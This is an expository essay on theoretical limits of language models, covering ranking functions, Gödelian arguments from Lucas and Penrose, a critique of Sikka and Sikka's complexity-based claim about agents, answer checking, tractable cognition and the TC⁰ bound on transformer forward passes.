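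One example from Li and colleagues repeats two steps for as long as x is positive: subtract y from x, then add 1 to y. If x starts at 5 and y at −2, x takes the values 5, 7, 8, 8, 7, 5, 2, −2, and the loop ends. Because x rises at first, it can't serve as a ranking function, and they show that no single linear formula in x and y can either. The pair −y and x works, because −y falls until y is positive, and from then on x falls until the loop ends.

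Every terminating program without random choices has a ranking function, so the undecidable problem is finding one. No method can do this for every program, but RAINFALL, with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash as its language model, found ranking functions that proved termination for 333 of the 358 C programs in its test. That was 22 more than PROTON 2.1, which won the termination category in 2026. All 358 programs terminate, so the test measured only how often the system finds a proof when one exists. When RAINFALL finds no proof within its budget, it answers "unknown".

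## Gödel's theorem and the comparison with people

Turing's theorem limits every program, so it can place language models below people only if people escape it. The best-known argument that people do relies on a related theorem, which the logician Kurt Gödel proved in 1931. The philosopher J. R. Lucas set out the argument in *Minds, Machines and Goedel* (1961), and the physicist Roger Penrose developed it in two later books. Both wrote about computers in general, but Guerzhoy notes that people sometimes use it against language models too.

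### What Gödel proved

A formal system consists of a precise language, a set of axioms, and rules for deriving further statements from them. Peano arithmetic, for example, starts from simple axioms about adding and multiplying whole numbers. A program can check whether a text is a proof in the system. The system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. An inconsistent system is useless, because by the ordinary rules of logic a contradiction implies every statement.

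Gödel gave each statement and proof a code number, so that he could rewrite statements about proofs as statements about numbers. For any formal system F that includes Peano arithmetic, he could then construct a sentence G about numbers that is true exactly when F does not prove G. The logician Solomon Feferman, in *Penrose's Gödelian argument*, states the first incompleteness theorem in two parts. If F is consistent, it does not prove G. If F also meets a stronger condition, it does not prove the negation of G. The stronger condition excludes any system that proves that some number has a property while also proving of each number 0, 1, 2 and so on that it lacks the property.

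To prove the first part, suppose F proved G. Checking that proof is a calculation F can carry out, so F would also prove "F proves G". But that is the negation of G, so F would be inconsistent. So if F is consistent, it does not prove G, and since this is what G states, G is true.

G amounts to the claim that a program searching through F's proofs in order, and stopping only if it finds a proof of G, will never stop. Goldbach's conjecture is a claim of the same kind. Peano arithmetic can prove that G is equivalent to the statement that F is consistent. Gödel's second theorem follows, which says that a consistent F cannot prove its own consistency.

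### Lucas's argument

Lucas treats machines as formal systems. A machine has a limited number of types of operation and built-in assumptions, so someone could in principle write down everything it does as a series of rule applications, which would be a proof. If the machine is consistent and can do arithmetic, there is a Gödel sentence that it cannot produce as true. A person can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that the sentence is true. Lucas concludes that the person is not that machine and, since the same argument applies to any other machine, that no machine is a complete model of the mind.

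An engineer could add the missing sentence to the machine's axioms, but the improved machine would have a new Gödel sentence. She could program it to keep adding Gödel sentences forever, but a finite rule would still generate all of them, so Gödel's theorem would apply to the enlarged system too. Lucas compares the dispute to a game in which his opponent must first commit to one definite machine and Lucas must then find something it cannot do.

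Even if Lucas's argument works, it shows less than critics of language models need. He calls the question that the machine cannot answer "a rather niggling, even trivial, question". He allows that machines may outdo people in nearly every other respect, and that someone could build a machine to simulate any particular piece of mental behaviour. He concludes that a mind is not a machine. To conclude that a machine cannot reason, you would also have to believe that reasoning requires recognising the truth of one's own Gödel sentence, but most people who reason well have never heard of Gödel sentences.

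### Turing's answer

Turing (1950) had already replied to an argument of this kind, which he called the mathematical objection. He imagined describing one machine to another and asking whether the described machine will ever answer "Yes" to any question. For a suitably chosen description, the machine being asked will answer wrongly or never answer. Turing accepted this, but pointed out that people had claimed "without any sort of proof" that the human intellect has no such limits. He added that outdoing one machine in this way does not mean outdoing all machines, since another may answer the question correctly.

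Lucas answers the second point but not the first. He argues that if the mind is a machine, it is one particular machine, so a person who could beat every candidate in turn would not be any of them. That is correct, but beating a few simple machines does not show that a person could beat every candidate, including those too complicated for anyone to survey.

People can't correctly answer some similar questions either. Lucas, like a language model, would be wrong whether he said yes or no to "Will you answer 'no' to this question?" Other people can answer the question about him correctly, but this doesn't make them a different kind of thing from Lucas.

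### Knowing that the system is consistent

The weakest premise is that a person can see that F's Gödel sentence, G, is true. Gödel's reasoning shows only that G is true if F is consistent, and F can prove that much itself. To go further than F, a person has to know that F is consistent. Hilary Putnam and Paul Benacerraf objected that a person may be unable to know this, and David Chalmers makes the same objection in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics* (1995). A system that captured all of someone's reasoning might be as complex as a human brain, and there is no reason to think anyone could tell whether such a system was consistent.

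It can be hard to tell whether even a very simple system is consistent. Suppose we add Goldbach's conjecture to Peano arithmetic as an axiom. If the conjecture is false, some even number is a counterexample, Peano arithmetic can prove this by calculation, and the new system is inconsistent. If the conjecture is true, the new system contains only truths and is consistent. A person would therefore have to know that Goldbach's conjecture is true to see that this system's Gödel sentence is true.

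Lucas replies that although no consistent system can prove its own consistency, people can argue informally for theirs, and must assume it to think at all. He also reports Putnam's suggestion, made in conversation, that people are inconsistent machines. Lucas answers that an inconsistent system would assert anything, whereas people treat their contradictions as mistakes and withdraw them. This is a fair description of people at their best, but being determined to avoid contradictions is not enough to tell whether a given system contains one. Lucas himself mentions that naive set theory seemed to be common sense but turned out to be inconsistent.

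### Penrose's two arguments

Penrose made the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and revised it in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). His main conclusion in the later book, more careful than Lucas's, is that mathematicians do not discover truths by using an algorithm they could know to be sound (one that yields only truths). Chalmers accepts this conclusion, which leaves open the possibility that mathematicians use a sound algorithm but cannot know that it is sound.

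Penrose tries to close this gap by arguing that mathematicians could check such an algorithm. It would consist of axioms and rules, and mathematicians would hardly rely on any they found dubious. Chalmers objects that some algorithms, such as a simulation of a brain, would not look like a list of axioms and rules. Any program that generates statements has an equivalent list, but the "rules" on it may be as complicated as the program itself. He gives neural networks as an example of programs that do not break down into axioms and rules of inference.

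In a reply to his critics, Penrose (1996) concedes that such an algorithm is logically possible but considers it far-fetched. It would have to settle subtle questions that the standard axioms of set theory leave open, and such questions made no difference to whether our ancestors survived. He thinks natural selection favoured a general ability to understand, which mathematicians now use for purposes other than those it evolved for. This is plausible, but it counts against the view that human reasoning is computational only if no program could produce that general ability, which is the point in dispute.

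Penrose's other argument does not require anyone to inspect the algorithm. Suppose that a system F captures all my methods of mathematical proof. I trust those methods, so I conclude that F is sound. It remains sound if I add the statement "F captures my methods", which is true by assumption. Call the enlarged system F′. Since F′ is sound, I conclude that its Gödel sentence is true. I used only my own methods and the added statement, so F′ should also prove the sentence, but Gödel's theorem shows that it cannot. Penrose infers that no system F captures my methods.

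Chalmers, who credits the idea to Daryl McCullough, replies that the contradiction comes from the reasoner's certainty that she is sound. Take any reasoner who is certain that she is consistent, whether or not she is a program, and let S be the sentence "She does not believe S". If she believed S, she would notice that she believed it, see that S was therefore false, and have contradictory beliefs. She can work this out herself, and since she is certain that she is consistent, she concludes that she does not believe S. But that conclusion is S, so she now believes S and has contradicted herself. This contradiction arises without supposing that a formal system captures her reasoning, so Penrose is not justified in blaming that supposition.

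Penrose answers that a reasoner can trust itself without contradiction if we consider only its claims that particular programs never stop. He imagines a device that asserts all the true claims of this kind and no false ones. It can believe in its own soundness because sentences like S are not of this kind, so it never has to judge them. But no program could do what this device does. The restriction doesn't help a program, because its own consistency amounts to the claim that a search for contradictions in its output never stops. That claim is of the permitted kind, and Gödel's second theorem applies to it. The device shows that something more powerful than a program could be certain of its own soundness, but not that people are entitled to such certainty. People may just have well-founded confidence in methods that could still turn out to be wrong, and Gödel's theorems don't prevent a program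 from having that.

Feferman criticizes Penrose's Gödelian argument but shares his conclusion. He considers a computational model of the mind extremely implausible, yet says the argument does nothing to strengthen that view. He is impressed that mathematicians find proofs through heuristics and insight, and check the result afterwards, rather than mechanically listing every possible proof. That separates people from a program that lists proofs, but language models don't list every possible proof either.

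Feferman also describes how logicians justify their belief that a system is consistent. They often show that it is consistent if some other system is, which helps when they have better reasons to trust the other system. People can learn a good deal about consistency this way, but only for one system at a time, and always by relying on something else. Lucas's argument requires people to be able to establish the consistency of any system proposed as a model of their minds.

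### Reasoners that make mistakes

Gödel's theorem applies only to consistent systems, and language models contradict themselves. Lucas's definition of a machine excludes language models. He allows a machine to make random choices, but only between steps that cannot lead to inconsistency. For example, it may add the same random number to both sides of an equation, but not a different number to each side. A language model that picks its tokens at random has no such restriction, and can write "7 + 5 = 13".

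Turing distinguishes between errors of functioning, in which a fault makes a machine depart from its design, and errors of conclusion, in which it produces a false statement. A language model can carry out every calculation in a forward pass correctly and still write something false. The facts about what the program does, such as which token it rates most likely after a given text, are consistent with each other, but the sentences it writes need not be.

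A consistent theory can contain false statements. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, it remains so when we add the false axiom that it is inconsistent. Adding a wrong sum, such as 7 + 5 = 13, would make it inconsistent, because Peano arithmetic can prove that 7 + 5 is not 13. Taken together, all the statements a language model would ever assert probably logically imply every sentence.

Gödel's theorem does not stop a language model from asserting its own Gödel sentence, if it has one, because the model could write any sentence. Asserting it would achieve little, since the model could also write the negation. Being able to write any sentence also does not help with the halting problem, because Turing's proof does not assume that the program is consistent.

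People also make mistakes, which weakens the argument on the human side. Penrose replies that mathematicians can correct their errors, and that he is concerned with what they can perceive in principle. He grants that it may seem reasonable to suppose that actual mathematicians are computational even if the ideal they aim for is not, but asks how they could then get anywhere near that ideal.

If we set aside people's errors, we should do the same for language models, for instance by having a separate program check their proofs and discard the bad ones. The model and the checker together prove only theorems of the checker's system, so Gödel's theorem applies to them if that system is consistent. It applies equally to a mathematician who accepts only what follows from a fixed set of axioms. Both the mathematician and a program can adopt new axioms. Lucas would answer that a program must choose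 its axioms at random or by a rule, and that Gödel's theorem still applies if it uses a rule, but he has not shown that people choose theirs in some third way.

### Landgrebe and Smith on complex systems

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith reach a similar conclusion without relying on Gödel's theorem in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*. William Rapaport (2023) sets out their argument in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*. They argue that the only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human "neurocognitive system" in software, which requires a mathematical model that predicts the system's behaviour. The human brain is a complex system, and they hold that such models are impossible for complex systems. They conclude that a machine with human-level general intelligence is impossible.

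Landgrebe and Smith argue that complex systems are hard to predict mainly because averaging over their behaviour loses information and because what a system does next depends on more than its last step or two. They treat language as such a system and conclude that there is no distribution from which anyone could sample adequate training data. They also think nobody could collect enough data to train a neural network to respond appropriately in any given conversation. Rapaport remarks that ChatGPT arguably already responds this way, although he doesn't think it understands what it writes.

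Rapaport's main objection is to Landgrebe and Smith's use of the word "impossible". They say that they mean mathematical impossibility, and give the halting problem as an example. The halting problem has been proved unsolvable, but Rapaport finds no comparable proof in their book. They argue that no known type of model can predict a complex system, and that a new type would require a revolution in mathematics. They cite the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg to rule out such a revolution, but even the best physicists can be wrong about what later mathematicians will discover.

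Rapaport also denies that artificial intelligence requires emulating a brain. In his view, a machine's abilities only need to fall within the human range, however it achieves them. He quotes the computer scientist Edward Fredkin's remark that we still don't understand feathers, but we can fly. A machine doesn't need a perfect model of the world either. Landgrebe and Smith point out that turbulence can't be calculated exactly, yet engineers build working machines without a perfect model, and people cope with the world using very incomplete ones.

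The decisive objection for reasoning, it seems to me, is that predicting a reasoner is a different task from reasoning, so a proof that such prediction is impossible would not show that reasoning is. For example, a teacher cannot predict what a colleague will write on the blackboard, but she can still prove the same theorem.

### If people have the same limits, and if they do not

Gödel drew a more cautious conclusion than Lucas or Penrose. In a 1951 lecture that Feferman quotes, he held that either the human mind "infinitely surpasses the powers of any finite machine" or there are absolutely unsolvable problems about whole-number equations. His theorem does not establish which of these is true.

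Suppose first that people, too, are unable to answer some mathematical questions. They still prove theorems, plan journeys and find faults in engines, so reasoning does not require the ability to answer every question. A critic who says that language models do not reason, on the grounds that they face an undecidable problem, would have to say the same of people.

Anyone who claims that people can do what no program can must show it without assuming it. A record of human answers could not show it, because a program could reproduce any finite record from a table. Penrose proposes that consciousness depends on quantum processes that no computer can simulate. He says that he has motivations for this besides Gödel's theorem, but Chalmers finds little reason to accept the proposal without the Gödelian argument, and Feferman calls the project "entirely quixotic". If Penrose's physics turned out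 to be right, the case for setting people apart from language models would rest on evidence about brains rather than on Gödel's theorem.

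## Running time and problems too costly to solve

Turing's and Gödel's theorems apply even to programs with unlimited running time. In practice a program has to finish, and some tasks take so many steps that no machine will ever complete them. The press reported one argument based on this limit, published in 2025, as a proof that AI agents cannot do useful work. The argument has more serious mathematical gaps than most of the papers on undecidability.

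### How costs grow

The Tower of Hanoi is a puzzle with three pegs and n disks of different sizes, stacked on one peg from the largest at the bottom to the smallest at the top. The player must move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. She has to move the other n − 1 disks to the spare peg before she can move the largest, and then move them again, onto the largest. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, so n disks take 2ⁿ − 1 moves.

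| n | n² | n³ | 2ⁿ − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,023 |
| 20 | 400 | 8,000 | 1,048,575 |
| 64 | 4,096 | 262,144 | about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ |

Solving the Tower of Hanoi with 64 disks would take about 585 billion years at one move a second. A computer a thousand times faster could handle only about ten more disks in the same time, whereas for a task that takes n³ steps it could handle inputs ten times as large.

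Computer scientists write O(n²) for a running time that grows no faster than n², ignoring constant multiples, where n is the input's length. They usually call a problem tractable if some program solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that are tractable in this sense. The class NP contains the yes-or-no problems whose "yes" answers have short proofs that a program can check within the same kind of limit on steps.

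Subset sum, the problem of deciding whether some of the numbers on a list add up to a given target, is in NP. For the list 3, 34, 4, 12, 5, 2 and the target 9, the answer is yes, and the proof is that 4 + 5 = 9. A list of 100 numbers has about 10³⁰ possible selections, but checking a proposed selection takes at most 99 additions.

A problem is NP-hard if a fast program for it would give us a fast program for every problem in NP. Subset sum and thousands of problems in scheduling, packing and routing are NP-hard. Most computer scientists believe that no such program exists (that is, P ≠ NP), but nobody has proved it.

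The Tower of Hanoi takes a long time to solve for the simpler reason that the list of moves is long, and this does not depend on any conjecture. Choosing each move is easy. On every other turn, the player moves the smallest disk, always in the same direction round the pegs. On the turns in between, she makes the only legal move that doesn't involve the smallest disk.

### Sikka and Sikka's theorem

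Sikka and Sikka (2025) argue in *Hallucination Stations* that language models must fail at any task that requires more computation than the models perform. If a text has N tokens and the model represents each as a list of d numbers, attention takes about N²d operations, because it compares every token with every other. For a given model, the number of operations depends only on the length of the text. Sikka and Sikka gave a small Llama model two 17-token prompts, one about renewable energy and one posing an equation, and it performed exactly 109,243,372,873 operations each time.

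Their Theorem 1 concerns a prompt of N tokens containing a task "of complexity O(n³) or higher", where n is smaller than N. They conclude that "an LLM, or an LLM-based agent, will unavoidably hallucinate in its response", and add that models cannot check the answers to such tasks either.

Sikka and Sikka use the word "hallucinate" more broadly than usual. They also count a correct answer as a hallucination if the model got it by accident, without carrying out the task correctly.

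The theorem's wording is also loose. O(n³) is an upper limit, so a task that takes only n steps is also "of complexity O(n³)". The intended tasks must be those that need at least about n³ steps. Even then, n³ is not always more than N²d, because n can be much smaller than N.

Their figure for the Llama model shows how much the formula leaves out. The model's lists have 3,072 numbers each, so N²d is only about 890,000 for 17 tokens, less than a hundred-thousandth of what they measured. Nearly all the work comes from multiplying by the model's 3.2 billion weights, which takes about two operations per weight for each token. Ignoring constants and smaller terms is legitimate when the question is how the number of operations grows, but we can't then use the formula to judge whether a particular short question is too hard.

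### The time hierarchy theorem and the examples

The proof relies on the time hierarchy theorem, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns published in 1965. It shows that programs with sufficiently more time can solve more problems. The theorem's own proof resembles Turing's. Suppose the time limit is n² steps. Program D takes the text of another program, runs that program on its own text until the limit, and gives the opposite answer. Any program that always finishes within the limit therefore gives a different answer from D when the input is its own text. D needs somewhat more than n² steps, because it also has to count the steps, but n³ is more than enough. So the problem D solves can be solved in n³ steps but not in n².

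This proves that such problems exist, but not that any particular everyday task is one of them. To prove that a task needs a certain number of steps, you have to rule out every faster method. Matrix multiplication, for instance, doesn't need n³ steps, because faster methods exist.

A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers. The schoolbook way to multiply two n × n matrices takes n³ multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that takes about n^2.81. Later methods have brought the exponent down to about 2.37, although those with the lowest exponents are too cumbersome to use. Nobody knows how much lower the exponent can go.

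Matrix multiplication fails as an example even if we accept that it takes n³ operations. A prompt that contains two n × n matrices has at least 2n² tokens, since each entry needs at least one. Sikka and Sikka's formula then gives at least 4n⁴d operations for one forward pass, which is more than n³. For two 100 × 100 matrices, the schoolbook method takes a million multiplications, while the formula gives the Llama model more than a trillion operations. One pass therefore has enough operations to multiply the matrices, but this doesn't prove that a transformer can do it, because the operations also have to be the right ones in the right order.

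Sikka and Sikka apply the example to matrices whose dimensions exceed the model's vocabulary size. Llama's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so a matrix that large would have more than 16 billion entries, but the largest context windows they mention hold about a million tokens.

Another of their examples is listing every string of k tokens from a set of n. There are nᵏ of them, so for large k nobody can write out the list, which is the same kind of difficulty as the Tower of Hanoi. They claim that a model also cannot give the number of these strings. But if every string counts, the number is nᵏ, which takes a few multiplications to work out.

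### One token and a whole answer

The most serious problem is that the bound covers only a single forward pass. A response of T tokens takes T passes, so the total work depends on the length of the response as well as the prompt. A commenter called hwayne made this objection on the programmers' forum Lobsters, pointing out that a processor does a fixed amount of work in each clock cycle but can still sort a list.

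If a model reads a prompt of 1,000 tokens and then writes a chain of thought of 100,000, it makes about 10,000 times as many comparisons between tokens as it needed to read the prompt, even if it stores and reuses its earlier calculations, as models normally do. The bound does apply to a model that has to give its answer as the very next token. The membership premise of the three-premise argument is therefore true of that model but false of one that can write a chain of thought first.

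Sikka and Sikka discuss reasoning models only briefly, and present their view as an intuition that they plan to analyse later. They doubt that extra tokens help, partly because each pass can still do only the same limited amount of computation, and a single step of the task may need more. But any computation can be divided into small steps, since a Turing machine reads and writes only one symbol at a time, however hard the problem is.

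They also argue that a model's token limit is far too small for many complex tasks. This is true of some tasks. For example, the solution for 20 disks takes more than a million moves, which a model can't write out in 100,000 tokens. But the operator sets this limit and can raise it. No realistic limit would be enough for 64 disks, but a person with a pencil or a conventional program couldn't realistically write out that solution either.

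The theorem also refers to agents, systems that call a language model repeatedly to carry out a task, often with access to other software. An agent can write a matrix-multiplication program and run it on an ordinary processor, and the amount of computation in a forward pass doesn't limit that program. Sikka and Sikka concede that several language models working together can do more than one model alone. This seems to undermine the theorem, because the models could be copies of one model, taking turns to read and extend the same text.

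In January 2026 Vishal Sikka, a former chief technology officer of the software company SAP, defended the paper in an interview with Wired. According to Futurism's *AI Agents Are Mathematically Incapable of Doing Functional Work, Paper Finds*, he said of agents that "there is no way they can be reliable". But he said that the limitation belongs to "a pure LLM" and that people can build components around language models to overcome it. That claim is much more defensible than the theorem, which explicitly includes agents, and it contradicts Futurism's headline. According to the article, the paper had not been peer reviewed.

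### Checking an answer

Sikka and Sikka argue that checking a solution generally takes at least as long as finding it. This claim matters even if a model can solve problems that require long computations, because people often propose using one model to check another. As hwayne objects, the claim confuses the time needed to check a solution with the time needed to find one. Subset sum is a counterexample if P ≠ NP, because checking a selection takes only a few additions.

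Matrix multiplication is a counterexample too. In the 1970s Rūsiņš Freivalds found a quick way to check whether an n × n matrix C is the product of A and B. His method is to pick a random list r of n zeros and ones, multiply B by r, multiply A by the result, and compare that with C times r. Multiplying a matrix by a list takes n² multiplications, so the whole check takes 3n². If C is correct, the two results always agree.

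Take this example, in which the last entry of C should be 50:

A = (1 2; 3 4), B = (5 6; 7 8), C = (19 22; 43 51)

With r = (1, 1), B times r is (11, 15), and A times that is (41, 93). But C times r is (41, 94), so C must be wrong. With r = (1, 0), both calculations give (19, 43) and the check misses the error. It catches the error whenever the second number in r is 1, which is half the time.

If C is wrong, the chance of catching the error is at least a half. Suppose the error is in column j. Changing the jth number in r from 0 to 1 changes the difference between the two results, so at least one of the two choices gives a nonzero difference and reveals the error. Repeating the check 20 times with new random lists brings the chance of missing an error below one in a million. For 1,000 × 1,000 matrices, the 20 checks take 60 million multiplications, compared with a billion for the schoolbook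 method.

Sikka and Sikka's main example of an answer that is slow to check comes from the travelling salesman problem, finding the shortest round trip through a set of cities. They assume that a checker must compare a proposed tour with every other tour to confirm that it is the shortest, without using bounds or other shortcuts. For 20 cities, there are about 6 × 10¹⁶ tours. But a method from 1962, which builds up the best routes through larger and larger groups of cities, needs only about n²2ⁿ steps for n cities. For 20 cities, that is about 400 million steps, which an ordinary laptop can do in seconds.

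They are right that this kind of checking can be hard. The running time of the 1962 method still doubles with each city, and nobody knows a way to prove that a tour is the shortest that is always short enough to check quickly. But it is easy to check that a tour is shorter than 1,000 kilometres, because you just add up the distances. Whether an answer is easy to check therefore depends on the question, and a delivery company may care more about staying under a certain distance than about having the shortest route.

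Cook (2025) points out in *Automation and Validation* that quick checks are useful in practice, because an AI that produces correct work 90% of the time can be very valuable if you have a way to identify the other 10%.

### Hard in the worst case

If P ≠ NP, no fast program gives the correct answer to an NP-hard problem on every input. A fast program may still give the correct answer on most inputs, or on the ones people care about.

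The standard example is satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true or false for each variable makes a logical formula true. For the formula "(x or y) and (not x or y) and (not y or z)", making y and z true works. With n variables there are 2ⁿ choices, and in 1971 Stephen Cook proved the problem NP-hard. Yet engineers routinely use satisfiability solvers to look for faults in chip designs, with formulas that can have millions of variables. A solver tries a value for one variable and works out what follows. When it reaches a contradiction, it identifies the values responsible and adds a rule that excludes that combination, which can eliminate an enormous number of choices at once.

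The same solvers can fail on small formulas. One family of formulas states that some number of pigeons, such as 15, fit into one fewer holes with no two sharing. In 1985 Armin Haken proved that when these formulas are refuted with the basic rule of inference behind such solvers, the number of steps grows exponentially with the number of pigeons. A person can see immediately by counting that the pigeons don't fit, and a solver with a built-in rule for counting can also refute the formulas quickly.

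The time needed to find exact answers also doesn't rule out approximate ones. If a detour between cities is never shorter than the direct route, a fast method from 1976 always finds a tour at most 50% longer than the shortest. Solvers can often give a much tighter guarantee by calculating a lower bound on the length of any tour. If a solver has shown that no tour is shorter than 980 kilometres, a tour of 1,000 kilometres is at most about 2% longer than the shortest, even if nobody ever finds the shortest.

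A system can also report that it hasn't finished, as satisfiability solvers do when they run out of time. A language model could do the same, so even a sound proof that a task requires too much computation would not imply that the model "will unavoidably hallucinate". Futurism cites OpenAI researchers who make this point about models in general, but adds that popular chatbots hardly ever express uncertainty.

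### Does worst-case cost predict failure?

If worst-case running time set the limit on language models, they should find NP-hard problems harder than sorting. In *LLM Complexity*, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) gave five open models twelve standard problems to solve without tools, using lists of 10 to 100 items. They ranked the problems by worst-case running time and by the average number of tokens the models wrote. The agreement between the two rankings ranged from 0.008 to 0.213, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation.

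With lists of 80 items, one model needed more tokens to reach 50% accuracy at sorting than at subset sum. Wu and colleagues suggest that sorting requires a long answer in which errors can accumulate, whereas a model can often solve subset sum by looking at part of the list. Subset sum can also be easy when the numbers are small. If 80 numbers are all between 1 and 100, there are about 10²⁴ possible selections but at most 8,001 different totals, which means that many of the totals can be reached in an enormous number of ways.

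Wu and colleagues' results show that a problem's complexity class poorly predicts how much a model will write when solving ordinary examples of it. Complexity theory concerns how the computation needed for the hardest inputs grows with their size. The results don't test that theory, because Wu and colleagues averaged over lists of up to 100 items that their own programs generated.

*Evaluating the Formal Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models through Chomsky Hierarchy* (2026) compared language models with conventional programs on formal tasks and found that the models did worse on tasks where the programs took longer to run. This finding is compatible with Wu and colleagues' result, because a program's running time reflects the computation needed for the actual inputs rather than the worst ones. The models were also tens of thousands to over 350,000 times slower than the programs.

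The paper also found that models usually did worse when they spent longer on a task, and concluded that more time is unlikely to overcome their limitations. That doesn't follow from the correlation, since harder tasks both take longer and produce more failures. Testing whether time helps requires varying it on the same task, as Wu and colleagues did by cutting off each chain of thought at lengths from 1,000 to 16,000 tokens and asking for an answer at each point. Still, the difference in speed is a good reason to let a model call a conventional program whenever one exists.

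### The same limits in people

People have limited time too, and some philosophers and psychologists have asked how anyone manages to think at all. The philosopher Jerry Fodor developed one version of this puzzle in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983) and *The Mind Doesn't Work That Way* (2000). He called it the frame problem, after the narrower problem in artificial intelligence of representing what an action leaves unchanged.

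Fodor observed that anything a person knows may be relevant to what she should believe next. A fact about botany may bear on an astronomer's theory. How well a new belief fits also depends on her beliefs as a whole, for instance on whether it makes them simpler. But a computation, as Fodor understood it, depends only on the local structure of the symbols it is working on. To take everything into account, it would have to examine the whole stock of beliefs each time, which would take far too long. A hundred beliefs have about 10³⁰ possible combinations. Fodor concluded that the computational theory of mind can explain specialised abilities such as parsing a sentence, but probably not general reasoning.

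His argument would also count against language models, but it depends on people being better at finding relevant information than they seem to be. People often overlook relevant facts and realise only afterwards that they knew something useful. An imperfect search for relevant information can take little computation. Attention, for instance, can miss what matters, as people can, but the computation it needs to compare every pair of tokens in a text of N tokens grows with N², not 2ᴺ.

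In *The Tractable Cognition Thesis* (2008), the cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij argues that human cognitive abilities must be tractable, because people have limited time and brainpower. If a psychologist's theory implies that people solve an NP-hard problem in full generality, the theory needs revising. People may be solving an easier version of the problem.

Van Rooij allows that version to be outside P, with a running time that grows exponentially with some feature of the input, provided that this feature stays small in the situations people face. Suppose a task takes 2ᵏ × n steps, where n is the number of facts and k is the number that conflict. With 1,000 facts, 10 of which conflict, it takes about a million steps. A method that took 2ⁿ steps would take about 10³⁰¹.

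If van Rooij is right, human reasoning does not require solving NP-hard problems in general, so any argument that language models cannot reason because they cannot solve such problems rests on a false premise. Running time alone would then not prevent a machine from doing what people do. Training might still fail to find a program that does it, and in 2024 van Rooij and colleagues published a theorem intended to show that no feasible training could find one.

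## What a transformer can compute, with and without written steps

A forward pass can include more than a trillion operations, but most of them run in parallel. Each layer processes all the tokens at once, and the layers run one after another. A model with 80 layers therefore has roughly 80 rounds in which one result can depend on another, regardless of input length. For some tasks, any fixed number of rounds seems to be too few once the input is long enough. The theorems about this limit concern a single forward pass, and most of them no longer apply when the model can write down enough intermediate results.

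### Circuits of fixed depth

Computer scientists describe such calculations as circuits. A circuit is a network of gates, each of which takes in bits (zeros and ones) and outputs one bit. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one of them is, and a NOT gate reverses its single input. A threshold gate compares the number of 1s among its inputs with a fixed limit. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) gives the example of a gate that outputs 1 if at most three of its inputs are 1, so it outputs 0 for 110011, which has four. The depth of a circuit is the number of gates on the longest path through it, which is also the number of rounds it needs if gates on the same level work simultaneously.

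Suppose we want to know whether a string of four bits contains an odd number of ones. One gate tests for at least three ones, another tests for at most three, and an AND gate combines them to test for exactly three. Three more gates test for exactly one, and an OR gate combines the two results. For 1011, both threshold gates for three output 1, so the circuit outputs 1. A string of a thousand bits needs about 1,500 gates instead of seven, but the depth is still three.

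The class TC⁰ contains the yes-or-no problems that circuits with threshold gates can solve when their depth is the same for every input length and their number of gates grows no faster than a fixed power of that length. AC⁰ is the corresponding class without threshold gates. The odd-or-even task, called parity, is in TC⁰, but Merrick Furst, James Saxe and Michael Sipser proved in the 1980s that it is not in AC⁰.

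### Parity and the kinds of attention

Parity matters for logic because an even number of nested negations preserves a statement's truth value and an odd number reverses it. Hahn (2019), in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, proved that transformers have trouble computing parity, though how much depends on the kind of attention.

With hard attention, each attention head (a part of a layer that gathers information separately from the others) takes information only from the highest-scoring token. Hahn shows that for any such transformer, we can fix a small share of the input's symbols so that the heads attend to them and the output depends on only a limited number of the remaining symbols, however long the input is. Flipping one of the ignored bits changes the correct answer but not the model's. The proof holds even if the transformer calculates with unlimited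 precision.

Language models actually use softmax attention, which gives every token some weight. Hahn proves a weaker result for this kind of attention. Changing one symbol in a text of *n* symbols changes the numbers from which the model makes its prediction by at most a constant divided by *n*. So on long inputs, the model assigns almost the same probabilities whether the number of ones is odd or even. This limits the model's confidence but not its accuracy, since a model that gives the right answer a probability of 50.01% still picks it.

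Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, chose a transformer's weights by hand so that it solves parity correctly for every string. They made it as confident as they liked by adding layer normalisation, a standard operation that rescales each list of numbers. Hahn also points out that, for any maximum length, some transformer solves parity perfectly up to that length. So the theorem that rules out parity altogether applies to a kind of attention that language models don't use, and the theorem about softmax attention, which they do use, doesn't rule it out.

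### One forward pass stays within TC⁰

Merrill and Sabharwal proved a limit that covers softmax and every other kind of attention. They assume that the model stores each value with a number of bits proportional to log *n*, where *n* is the number of tokens. Numbering the positions in the text takes about that many bits. A million tokens would require 20 bits, and real models typically calculate with 16 or 32. Under this assumption, every problem that a transformer can solve in one forward pass is in TC⁰.

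The proof builds a circuit that imitates the transformer on a text of *n* tokens. If each value has *c* log *n* bits, it has only *n*ᶜ possible settings, so a table with *n*ᶜ rows can describe any calculation on it. With 1,024 tokens and ten bits, for example, the table has 1,024 rows. A circuit of depth three can look up the answer in the table. Attention also adds up numbers from all *n* tokens, which threshold gates can do at a fixed depth *s*. For a transformer with *L* layers, the whole circuit has depth 3 + (9 + 2*s*)*L*. This doesn't depend on *n*, so the depth doesn't grow with the length of the text.

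The circuits must also meet a condition called uniformity. Each circuit handles inputs of only one length, so solving a problem takes a family of circuits, one for each input length. If the circuits in a family can be completely unrelated, they can solve even some undecidable problems, because each circuit can have the answer for its own length built in. Merrill and Sabharwal show that one program, using memory proportional to log *n*, can generate all the circuits they need. Their limit is therefore a class of problems that real programs can solve.

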